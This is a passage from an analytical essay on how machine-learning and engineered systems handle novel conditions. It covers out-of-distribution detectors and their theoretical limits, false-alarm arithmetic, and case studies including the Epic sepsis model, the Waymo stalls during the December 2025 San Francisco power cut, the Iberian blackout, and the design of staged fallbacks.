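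Results for cyclones are more mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 storms. FGN, a Google DeepMind model, located the storm better than the European system for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025, but its peak winds were too weak. It reproduced the link between wind and pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83 against −0.88 in the reference data, even though its training scored each variable at each place separately. But the training data contained wind and pressure together, so FGN didn't have to learn the link from separate records.

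None of these newer comparisons answers the question that Sun and colleagues asked, so it is still unknown how the newer models would handle a storm stronger than any they had trained on. A temperature that breaks the record in one town can be common elsewhere in a global training set, and Chalumeau and colleagues did not withhold any storm strengths from training. The replies do show that AI models handle local records better than critics had claimed, which fits the partial success across ocean basins.

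### What would settle the question

The obvious next step in weather is to repeat the deletion experiment with a newer probabilistic model, and with heatwaves and floods as well as cyclones. If such a model forecast Category 5 storms without having trained on Categories 3 to 5, the failure reported in 2025 would look like a weakness of one early model. Repeating the experiment would take considerable computing time. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because it needed little computing to train, yet each copy still took about a week on four graphics processors, or roughly 700 processor-days for all 25.

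For driving, a company could record the same roads on dry days, dry nights, snowy days and snowy nights. It would train one model on all four conditions and another on the same number of records without the snowy nights, then compare the two on real snowy nights. Using the same roads would avoid the problem with the urban scenes in VISTA. The pretraining data would also have to exclude snowy nights, or the experiment would only show again that someone else's data can supply the missing combination.

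The experimenters would have to choose many combinations in advance, because some pairs of conditions interact and others don't. They should include some pairs that they suspect interact, such as headlights and falling snow. They could then check whether the difference between the two models shrinks as the models grow. If it shrank to almost nothing even for the interacting pairs, companies would have much less reason to collect specific combinations. If it shrank only for pairs whose effects add, companies would still have to find out which pairs those are.

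The number of tests needed depends on how reliable the system has to be. At the usual 5% significance level, the experimenters need about 200 trials of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 80% success. To have the same chance of detecting a difference between 99.9% and 99.8%, they need about 23,500 trials of each model, all on snowy nights.

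## Do monitors catch the novelty that causes harm?

A company that cannot run thousands of trials on snowy nights may hope that a monitor will at least warn it when the model is about to fail. But a monitor scores novelty, and a model can handle a new scene well or fail on a familiar one. Suppose a car meets 10,000 scenes:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | 9,890 | 10 |
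| New scene | 60 | 40 |

A perfect novelty monitor flags the 100 new scenes and nothing else. It catches 40 of the model's 50 mistakes, but the other 60 alarms are for scenes the model handled correctly.

### Novelty and error

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers should judge a monitor by the mistakes it catches. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

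$$D_f=\{x: f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct one. The scope is more clearly defined than the edge of the training distribution. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. Each answer was either right or wrong, even though nobody can say at which step the photographs became new.

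They then asked how safe a perfect novelty detector would be. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of novel images: three of unfamiliar objects, three of altered photographs (brightened, blurred or pixelated), and three of adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool the network. With two networks, this made 54 tests. Since they knew which images were novel, they could simulate a detector that flagged every novel image and no others. It typically missed more than 7% of the network's mistakes in the tests with unfamiliar objects, and a larger share in those with altered and adversarial images.

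The 7% depends on the mix of images. Suppose a test contains 10,000 familiar images, of which the network gets 93.7% right, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones. The network gets every unfamiliar image wrong because the right answer isn't among its classes. The perfect detector then catches 10,000 of the 10,630 mistakes, or 94%. If only one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, the detector catches one of about 631 mistakes. In ordinary service, most of a model's mistakes may therefore be on familiar inputs, where a novelty detector doesn't help.

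The detector is still useful because nobody has measured the model's error rate in conditions it has never met. For familiar conditions, engineers can estimate that rate by testing and design the rest of the system to tolerate the mistakes.

Guérin and colleagues also ran six real monitors on the 54 tests, and the monitors ranked differently on novelty detection than on catching mistakes. One simple remedy was to take the training images that the network had misclassified out of the set that defined "normal" for its monitor. One network had misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Removing such images raised the share of mistakes that one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were correct.

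Aviation researchers have adopted this distinction. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* treats detecting inputs outside the model's scope as a separate task from checking the operational design domain and detecting novelty. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that looks inside the network for the features the landing model normally relies on and discards the model's answer if they are missing. An image of a runway can look normal and produce a confident answer even when those features are absent.

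Safety engineers who defend novelty detection use the term more broadly than its critics do. Hodge and colleagues say it should identify, among other things, uncertainty in the model and unsafe outputs. They also want it to show when the assumptions behind a system's safety case no longer hold. An alarm on a snowy night is useful for this even if the car drives perfectly, because the company's safety evidence did not cover such nights.

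### The wrong questions

A stronger objection is that most detectors for neural networks don't measure novelty. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a score based on features measures whether the network's internal numbers are unusual, and a score based on softmax or energy measures whether the network is unsure which class to choose. Neither shows whether the input comes from a different distribution.

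In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two largely overlapped. A novelty score based on distance in feature space ranked a dog above a familiar image only 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

To find out how much better any feature-based score could do, the researchers trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, though a real monitor never has novel images to train on. On difficult sets, even this classifier could not fully separate the two, so the features lacked some of the information needed to tell them apart. Irrelevant features caused some of the remaining loss in performance. Selecting the most useful features improved the distance score by more than ten percentage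 points on average, but a selection that helped with one kind of novelty made the score worse on others.

Uncertainty is an unreliable sign of novelty because many ordinary photographs contain several objects, and a network is rightly unsure which one to name. Across 14 models, monitors based on uncertainty accepted more than 60% of novel images on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

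Li and colleagues tested the usual remedies too:

- Measuring disagreement between plausible models, as ensembles do, worked less well as the familiar training data grew, because the models came to agree everywhere.
- Training a network to be unsure about a collection of outliers improved detection of most new classes, but cut its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for novelty resembling its examples. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
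- Larger models with broader pretraining did better. The largest they tested still had an error of over 5% that no feature-based score could remove.

They recommend first deciding whether to detect a change or cope with it, since a network trained to ignore lighting detects lighting changes poorly.

Part of the poor record comes from bad tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces one benchmark's failure to a class that appeared in both the training data and the supposedly novel set. Removing the flaw raised the score from 32.6%, well below guessing, to 91.1%. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) found that cleaning 11 older test sets cut the average error, at the same 95% setting, from 22.6% to 12.2%. But its own new test set was hard for all 21 detectors it tried, the best of which had an error of 64.4%. Cleaner tests therefore improve detectors' scores on easy novelty, but the hard cases remain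 unsolved. *Decodable but Not Detectable* presents its findings as reinforcing those of Li and colleagues, and the newer results fit that reading.

A better approach is to combine scores and judge them by the mistakes they prevent. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) combined a novelty score with a confidence score and consistently got better results than with a single score. Li and colleagues had found no consistent gain from adding two such scores, but they measured only novelty detection. The 2026 paper also counted wrong answers on familiar images, which a confidence score is better suited to catching. The gain was much smaller for novel images that resembled familiar ones, and out-of-distribution combinations usually resemble familiar cases.

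Outside image recognition, results are no better. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials, where a new material can make a prediction unreliable. Even choosing the best distance-based detector for each setting gave an average AUROC of only 55.3%. When models could decline to answer, using the detectors to decide which predictions to withhold achieved at most 37% of the improvement over random abstention that perfect decisions would have brought.

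### What no detector can do

Some of these failures follow from mathematics and will affect any future detector, though others might be due to immature methods. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proved that for essentially any score of a single input, there is some kind of novelty that the score detects no better than guessing, even if the designers know the exact distribution of familiar inputs.

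The reason is that a score reduces the whole input to one number. The T-squared chart for the gas tank gives the same score to (2, 2), hot with high pressure, and to (−2, −2), cold with low pressure. Suppose a fault turns every cold, low-pressure reading into its hot, high-pressure mirror image. The tank is now always hot, but the scores keep their usual distribution, so the chart flags as many readings as before. A chart of average temperature would soon reveal this fault, but would miss the leak that showed up as a hot tank with low pressure. Engineers can add charts, but they have to decide which faults matter.

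Zhang and colleagues also proved that no test is perfect when familiar and novel inputs overlap. Suppose a healthy motor's vibration readings follow a bell curve centered on 0 and a faulty motor's follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the monitor may flag only 1% of healthy readings, its best limit is 2.33, which catches 37% of faulty readings.

Li and colleagues also use these two curves to show that, when healthy and faulty readings overlap, a monitor with a better model of healthy motors can be worse at detecting faults. A monitor that has a perfect model of the healthy distribution and flags improbable readings scores a faulty reading above a healthy one 85.5% of the time. One that flags high readings does so 92.1% of the time, because it doesn't raise alarms for unusually low readings. But the engineers could not learn from records of healthy motors alone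 that faults raise the vibration.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked what a detector can learn from familiar cases alone. Let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ be the error rate of a detector $h$ on familiar cases, $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ its error rate on novel ones, and $\alpha$ the share of cases that are novel. Learning can succeed only if

$$\min_h\bigl[(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha R_{\text{out}}(h)\bigr]=(1-\alpha)\min_h R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\min_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

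(Strictly, the theorem uses limits of the error rates where no minimum exists.) A single detector must be able to achieve both the lowest possible error rate on familiar cases and the lowest possible error rate on novel cases. A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar cases, and one that rejects everything makes none on novel cases. If the two kinds of case overlap, no single detector can avoid errors on both, and the best compromise depends on $\alpha$, which the familiar records do not contain.

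Even without overlap, the records may leave open where the familiar region ends. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) worked out which further assumptions restore a guarantee:

| Assumption | Can a detector learn from enough familiar cases? |
|---|---|
| Familiar and novel cases don't overlap | Not in general |
| A gap of at least a known size separates them | Yes |
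| They don't overlap, and the density of one kind changes smoothly at a limited rate | Yes |
| They don't overlap, and the familiar region is convex (a straight line between two points in it never leaves it) | Not with two or more measurements |
| The same, and the familiar cases have a continuous density | Yes |

If engineers assume a gap or a smooth density, they can also calculate in advance how many records are enough, provided the familiar cases lie in a region of limited size. No such number exists if they instead assume a convex region with a continuous density.

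The assumption of a gap is the easiest to use, since a detector can flag any input that is too far from every record. But the detector needs records near almost every familiar case to avoid false alarms. If ten measurements each range from 0 to 1 and familiar cases fill the whole range, dividing each measurement into steps of 0.2 again gives $5^{10}$ cells, almost ten million. The guarantee can therefore require as many records as covering every combination would.

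A detector that accepts only the convex region spanned by the recorded combinations catches some missing combinations but not others. If every factor is a yes-or-no question, each combination is a corner of a cube, and no corner lies between the others. The detector therefore always flags an unrecorded combination, such as a snowy night. (The theorem itself requires continuous measurements.) But suppose a machine has run at low, medium and high speed with light, medium and heavy loads, in every combination except medium speed with a medium load. The detector would accept that combination because it lies in the middle of the recorded ones, even if running that way shakes the machine apart.

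Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when novel images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, but that no single algorithm should be expected to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri are more hopeful, and suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data have some of these properties. Their suggestion is plausible for fog or a broken camera, but less so for out-of-distribution combinations, which are by definition close to familiar data.

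Newer methods have the same limitation. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests whole batches of data for shifts that harm PFNs, a type of model for tabular data. It guarantees a limit on false alarms even with a finite number of records, but it may not guarantee detection when the new data are close to the old. The test may still work in practice in such cases.

A monitor that keeps adjusting its threshold to recent data faces a further trade-off. Without labels, it cannot tell a stream that contains novel cases from one in which such cases have become normal. According to *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a monitor that must limit false alarms to a rate $\alpha$ in the second situation can, in the worst case, catch no more than this share of the novelty in the first:

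$$\kappa=\frac{\alpha}{\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of the stream that is novel. With 5% novel cases and a false-alarm limit of 10%, the ceiling is 69%. With a limit of 1%, it falls to about 17%.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when harmful novelty is rare. Suppose one period in 10,000 contains harmful novelty, and a monitor catches 95% of it with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Then

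$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.95\times 0.0001}{0.95\times 0.0001+0.01\times 0.9999}\approx 0.0094$$

In a million periods, the monitor gives 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about 1% of its alarms are correct. If a period is one minute of driving, the monitor gives a false alarm about every 100 minutes, and the car meets harmful novelty about once every 167 hours.

Catching more novelty barely raises the share of alarms that are correct, which would be only 1% even if a monitor missed nothing. A monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,500 to catch 95% of novel cases and have half of its alarms be correct. Setting a conformal threshold for that rate would take at least that many normal cases.

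An alarm is still informative, because harmful novelty is about 95 times more likely after an alarm than before it. If acting on the alarm would reliably prevent the harm, it is worthwhile whenever the harm is at least 106 times as bad as the response itself. Slowing down for a few seconds on a quiet road easily meets that standard, but stopping in a freeway lane may not.

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. In the two-stage system for robots described earlier, the language model triggered a safety measure in 89% of dangerous surprises and 10% of harmless ones. If those rates held here, about 8% of the remaining alarms would be correct. An equally good, independent second detector would raise that share to 47%, but two detectors are unlikely to be independent because the same odd but harmless scenes tend to cause false alarms in both.

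Statistical guarantees don't change this arithmetic. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) provides upper limits on the share of flagged cases that are false. These limits help in deciding how many alarms to investigate, but if 99% of the alarms are false, a valid limit will usually be 99% or higher.

### Alarms in hospitals

Hospitals have more experience than most industries with alarms from predictive models. The best-known case is a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was made by Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software. The model predicts a disease rather than detecting novelty, but the same arithmetic applies to its alerts.

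In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Given one stay with sepsis and one without, the model scored the one with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported. At the threshold they studied, it raised an alert in 18% of stays but still missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model flagged a patient who had not received timely antibiotics in only 7% of all sepsis cases, so most of its correct alerts were for patients who did receive them in time.

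COVID-19 then changed the mix of hospital patients. A second study led from Michigan, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), found that total alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had postponed routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Alert counts alone cannot show whether the increase came from sicker patients or a failing model. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

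Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients first. Kamran and colleagues (2024) later studied the original version and found that it did no better than chance when they excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness. Its predictions had apparently relied on tests and treatments that doctors ordered because they already suspected the illness.

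Accuracy can also fail to reveal a change in the data. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), Kore and colleagues studied chest X-rays from before and during the arrival of COVID-19, along with shifts they created artificially. They found that tracking a model's performance was a poor way to detect changes in the data. One general reason is that an accuracy score covers only the findings the model is designed to detect, so it can stay level while a disease outside that set becomes common among patients.

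Kore and colleagues also found that detection depended heavily on the number of images. For example, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12% in the share of X-rays with some feature, a hospital needs about 3,800 images from before the change and as many from after it. At 200 X-rays a day, collecting the later images takes 19 days, so this kind of monitor can't protect the first patients affected, only later ones.

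Their result supports monitoring inputs, but it shows novelty without a measured loss of accuracy, and Guérin and colleagues distinguish between the two. A 2025 study by Subasri and colleagues, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, therefore looked for shifts that harm a model's predictions. It covered about 143,000 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto and found significant shifts linked to the type of hospital, the way patients were admitted and the laboratory tests in use. Finding harmful shifts is closer to what a hospital needs, but a drop in a model's accuracy doesn't necessarily harm patients, because harm also depends on what doctors do with the predictions.

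### When the light changes in a factory

Many factories use a novelty detector as the inspection system itself. Because defects are too rare and varied to collect, the system learns from images of good parts and flags whatever looks different. A change in lighting can therefore make it flag good parts.

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) includes tests for this problem. It has more than 8,000 high-resolution images from eight inspection tasks, some involving transparent or overlapping objects and very small defects, and part of the test set has changed lighting. Leading methods averaged below 60% on a measure of how well they located the defects, so many of them had trouble even without the lighting change.

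A rise in false alarms can make such a system nearly useless. Suppose one part in 1,000 is defective, and the system catches 95% of defects and wrongly flags 1% of good parts. About 9% of the flagged parts are then defective. If a new lamp raises the false-alarm rate to 10%, that share drops below 1%, and workers may stop checking. Engineers could train the system to ignore brightness, but it might then miss a stain that shows only as a slightly darker patch.

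Monitoring sensor data is similarly difficult. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) tested a detector on time series recorded under changed operating conditions. When set to catch 95% of the changed cases, the detector also flagged an average of 71.9% of the unchanged ones. If one case in 10,000 were changed, about 0.013% of such a detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 0.01% of cases picked at random.

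### A test of whether monitors prevent harm

None of these studies measured whether a monitor prevented accidents or deaths. Engineers can measure how often a monitor raises false alarms on normal cases, but *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that they cannot establish an absolute detection rate for unknown cases because they have no representative sample of them. They can calculate a minimum detection rate if they know some of the ways a system leaves its intended scope and how often those occur. In the paper's example, a car is built for use in Germany, and half of its exits from that scope happen when it leaves the country. If its location system detects this 99% of the time, it detects at least 49.5% of all exits.

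A useful laboratory test would withhold many combinations from both the model and the monitor, fix the threshold in advance, and count the harmful mistakes that the monitor caught early enough for the system to respond. It should include familiar cases that the model gets wrong and new ones that it gets right. But the experimenters would still choose the combinations, so only a trial in service could include combinations nobody had thought of.

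In such a trial, a company would install the same monitor in all its cars. A randomly chosen half would slow down or stop when the monitor raised an alarm, while in the other half the monitor would only record its alarms. The company would then compare all accidents in the two groups, including those caused by the stops.

Suppose harmful novelty occurs in one minute out of 10,000 and leads to an accident one time in 100, and the monitor prevents half of those accidents. A trial comparing driving with and without the monitor would need about 47 million minutes per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, counting only accidents of this kind. At 25 mph, that is nearly 20 million miles per group, or about ten weeks for a fleet the size of Waymo's. Including other accidents would add noise and lengthen the trial. Few hospitals or factories could collect that much evidence alone, but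 many could do so together.

Over those 47 million minutes, the monitor would prevent about 24 accidents and cause about 470,000 false alarms. If one false alarm in 20,000 led to an accident, the monitor would cause as many accidents as it prevented.

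## Is there a safe fallback when many systems meet the same novelty?

A trial like that counts each stop as a separate event with its own small risk. But the stops are connected when one cause halts hundreds of cars in the same part of a city, as happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

### The San Francisco power cut

That Saturday, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had built its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but sometimes a car first requested confirmation from a remote operator that it could go, and waited at the junction for an answer.

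According to the timeline Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities regulator, its cars met dark signals from about noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At around 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stayed where they were. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but people had to retrieve a car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

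*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on everyone else. A disabled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third was in the way at the substation fire itself. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold.

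Neither Waymo's figures nor the city's measure the harm very well. Waymo's 1,593 stops include some with ordinary causes, such as a congested merge. The city counted 42 reported incidents, compared with six the previous Saturday, but it may have missed some because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

These cars had encountered dark signals and crowded junctions before. The new condition was the number of cars requesting help at the same time, which was a problem more for the remote operators than for the driving model. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the breakdown looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He also called it "entirely foreseeable", Smart Cities Dive reports, whereas Waymo called the circumstances a "novel challenge". Koopman has the better case, because power cuts are a known hazard and Waymo had already used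 the same confirmation procedure in smaller outages.

Problems with the phone network may have contributed to the delay. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and a Waymo spokesperson quoted by Lightsource blamed some of the delay on local connectivity. Waymo's January filing mentions only the volume of requests, so it is unclear how much each cause mattered.

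### How a backlog forms

Waymo has declined to disclose how many remote operators its fleet has, so nobody outside the company can reconstruct the real queue. Invented numbers can still illustrate the mechanism.

Suppose 20 operators take 30 seconds over each request, so together they can clear 40 a minute. On a normal day, a fleet of 2,000 cars sends them 13 requests a minute. If the requests are independent, only about one in 60,000 will arrive when every operator is busy. Judging by records from normal days, the company would therefore seem to have more operators than it needs.

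Now the signals go dark, and the same cars send 80 requests a minute. The number waiting after $t$ minutes is at most

$$(80-40)\,t$$

Up to 400 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and a car that joins the queue then will wait another ten. The true number is lower, because a waiting car doesn't reach the next dark signal and ask again. If waiting cars send no further requests, it is about 330. The queue then levels off at 1,000 cars, half the fleet. Requests have risen about sixfold, while the wait has grown from practically nothing to 25 minutes.

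More vehicles wait if operators need longer to judge a chaotic junction. At 45 seconds per request, operators clear only about 27 a minute, and two-thirds of the fleet waits.

Even this calculation leaves out where the cars are on the street. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If five cars are stuck in a line, an answer to the fifth is useless until the first has moved. Answering requests in order of arrival doesn't account for this. Smith suspects that a system that treats each car as independent will struggle to free the right cars first. He admits that he is speculating about the causes, but photographs of robotaxis blocking each other support his point that the cars are not independent.

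Waymo has since added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can now mark a region as having a blackout. A Waymo manager told a city hearing that cars at dark signals in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). SFCTA's account of the hearing also mentions a system for triaging problems.

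Cutting requests at the source is probably the right decision, since a confirmation that arrives 25 minutes late is of little use. But it also removes a human check when street conditions are most unusual. Waymo reported that police had to direct traffic at some intersections during the power cut. An officer's hand signals override the four-way-stop rule, and the Austin crash happened at a junction where officers were directing traffic. A car that no longer requests confirmation at a dark signal still needs some way to recognise when an officer is directing traffic.

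### The Iberian blackout

A robotaxi company can suspend its service while it works out what is wrong, but a power grid cannot, because it has to match supply to demand at every moment. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed completely, cutting off 25,638 MW of demand in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to Digital Substation.

The blackout is relevant here because many protective devices, each sensible for the equipment it protected, reacted to the same unfamiliar condition at once. No machine-learning model caused it. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, presents the findings of the 49 experts who investigated the blackout for the association.

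The unfamiliar condition was rapidly rising voltage. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth through the grid without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while anything that supplies it, such as a long, lightly loaded power line, raises the voltage.

Earlier that day, operators had damped oscillations, which are swings of power between distant parts of the European grid. Their measures left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Spain also has shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but its operators switch them by hand and had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage was low. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and the operators had no time to connect the rest.

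| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Iberia loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Power plants disconnect at high voltage to protect their own equipment. But many of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each one that disconnected raised the voltage for the others. As a toy example, suppose several plants disconnect at 436, 437, 438 kilovolts and so on. If each disconnection raises the voltage by 0.5 kilovolts, only the first plant disconnects when the voltage reaches 436. If the voltage rises by 1.5 kilovolts each time, the first disconnection triggers the second, and so on until all the plants have disconnected.

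Spain had very little margin between normal operating voltages and those at which generators could disconnect. Meyer-Tien explains in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that the upper limit for normal operation was 435 kilovolts, and generators were free to disconnect at 435 or 440. Portugal's upper limit was 420. Many plants also had protection settings that did not follow the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

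Plants that could have held the voltage down did little. Many solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When such a plant's output falls, it absorbs less reactive power and the voltage rises. Conventional plants were supposed to help control voltage, but the rules didn't specify how quickly they had to respond. The number of voltage-controlling plants scheduled for that day was the lowest of 2025, according to EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry.

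The last safeguard was automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when the frequency falls. It is a good response to a shortage of power, but this collapse was driven by high voltage, and load shedding activated in both countries without stopping it. Disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further because the lines then carry less power.

Engineers already knew each of the factors in the Iberian blackout, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes its cascade of disconnections with rising voltage as the first in a blackout on the continental European grid. The rule that a grid must survive any single loss offers limited protection against such a cascade, because the same rising voltage disconnected plants in several provinces within 20 seconds. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* notes that the panel found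 no single root cause and that the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, denied any wrongdoing.

### What stopping means

"Stop if in doubt" is a different instruction for different equipment:

| System | What a stop leaves behind | Time until serious harm | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a freeway | A stationary obstacle in fast traffic | Seconds | The attention and brakes of other drivers |
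| Chemical plant in mid-reaction | Hot material that goes on reacting | Minutes or less | Cooling, or a way to end the reaction |
| Power grid | Homes, pumps and phone masts without supply | Immediate for some users, hours for others | Plants that can start without outside power |
| Ventilated patient | A person who may be unable to breathe | A few minutes | Another machine, or someone to pump air by hand |

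The car has the best stop state of the four, but how safe it is depends on where the car stops. A driver approaching the stopped car at 100 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 91 metres to stop on a dry road.

Gioino (2026) reports that on 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads, leaving passengers stuck for up to two hours. Some cars stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Passengers could open the doors, but GDN Online writes that some hesitated to get out into heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries and suspected a system failure, so novel conditions may not have been the cause, but the stopped cars posed the same danger either way.

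Smith wants the definition of a minimal risk condition (a car's stable stop) to include a minimum standard. He says a car that pauses in an active lane in a way no human driver would arguably should not count as highly automated. That seems reasonable, because without such a standard a car can meet the definition by stopping in a way that creates the hazard the fallback should prevent.

A complete stop can be the worst choice for the chemical plant. In the earlier reactor example, the reaction gave off 8 MW of heat at 190 °C, and its heat output doubled with every ten-degree rise. Suppose the vessel holds 20 tonnes of liquid that takes 2.5 kilojoules to warm one kilogram by one degree, with plenty of material left to react. If the fallback shuts down everything, including the coolant pumps, the liquid reaches 200 °C in about 45 seconds and 210 °C about 23 seconds later. A safe fallback would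 cut the feed but keep the cooling at full power.

Restoring power after the blackout took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain, Meyer-Tien writes. With recovery this slow, engineers can't shut down a grid as a precaution against an uncertain model.

### Can hospital staff take over?

Software that adjusts a ventilator can at least leave the last settings in place and alert staff. Whether that is safe depends on how many patients need help at once. If a new disease made lungs respond differently from those in the training data, the software might hand back control for 20 patients at the same time. With four qualified staff who each need five minutes per patient, the last patients would wait 20 minutes to be seen. Many patients could probably tolerate that wait on their old settings, but those who depend on the ventilator could not if the fallback had switched it off.

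The sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan come closest to a real case. When the hospital turned them off in April 2020, the tool in effect abstained for every patient. Doctors could carry on because the alerts had only advised them. But the two Michigan studies of the model did not measure whether doctors recognised sepsis later or missed more cases after the shutdown, so they don't show that the fallback was safe. They are also poor evidence about tools that staff depend on more heavily.

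Workload is easier to estimate. If a hospital takes 200 chest X-rays a day and its tool abstains on 5% of them, a radiologist has to read ten images, which takes 50 minutes at five minutes each. If a new illness raises the share to 60%, the radiologist has to read 120 images, which takes ten hours. A pandemic would also increase the number of patients and keep some staff at home.

The San Francisco power cut created this kind of double burden outside a hospital. It stalled the robotaxis and also made the people who had to deal with them unusually busy. That day, the city's emergency operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and its fire department received 58% more. Most of those calls had nothing to do with robotaxis.

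Staff may also lose practice at work that a tool normally does. Smith cites a federal advisory committee's 2024 recommendation that planners study how a loss of skills would affect evacuations and other emergencies. Hospitals could test this by switching a tool off without warning for many simulated patients and measuring how long staff take to reach correct decisions.

### Failing in stages

Designers of fallbacks reply that useful states exist between normal operation and a full stop. In staged degradation, a system shuts down its functions a few at a time, starting with those least important for safety. The reactor might first reduce its feed, then run the cooling at full power, and only then add a chemical that stops the reaction.

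The invented robotaxi fleet could do something similar. It stops accepting new trips when requests to operators reach 30 a minute, while the operators can still keep up. At 40, cars at dark traffic signals follow the four-way-stop rule without asking, unless they detect something else unusual. If the queue still grows, cars pull over in the next legal space, empty cars first.

The queue clears much sooner if the second stage starts early. Suppose this stage cuts requests from 80 a minute to 30, and the operators can then reduce the backlog by ten a minute. If it starts one minute into the surge, when 40 cars are waiting, the queue clears in four minutes. If the company waits until 400 cars are in the queue, clearing it takes 40 minutes. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests began to surge, and most of the city's incident reports date from the two hours after that.

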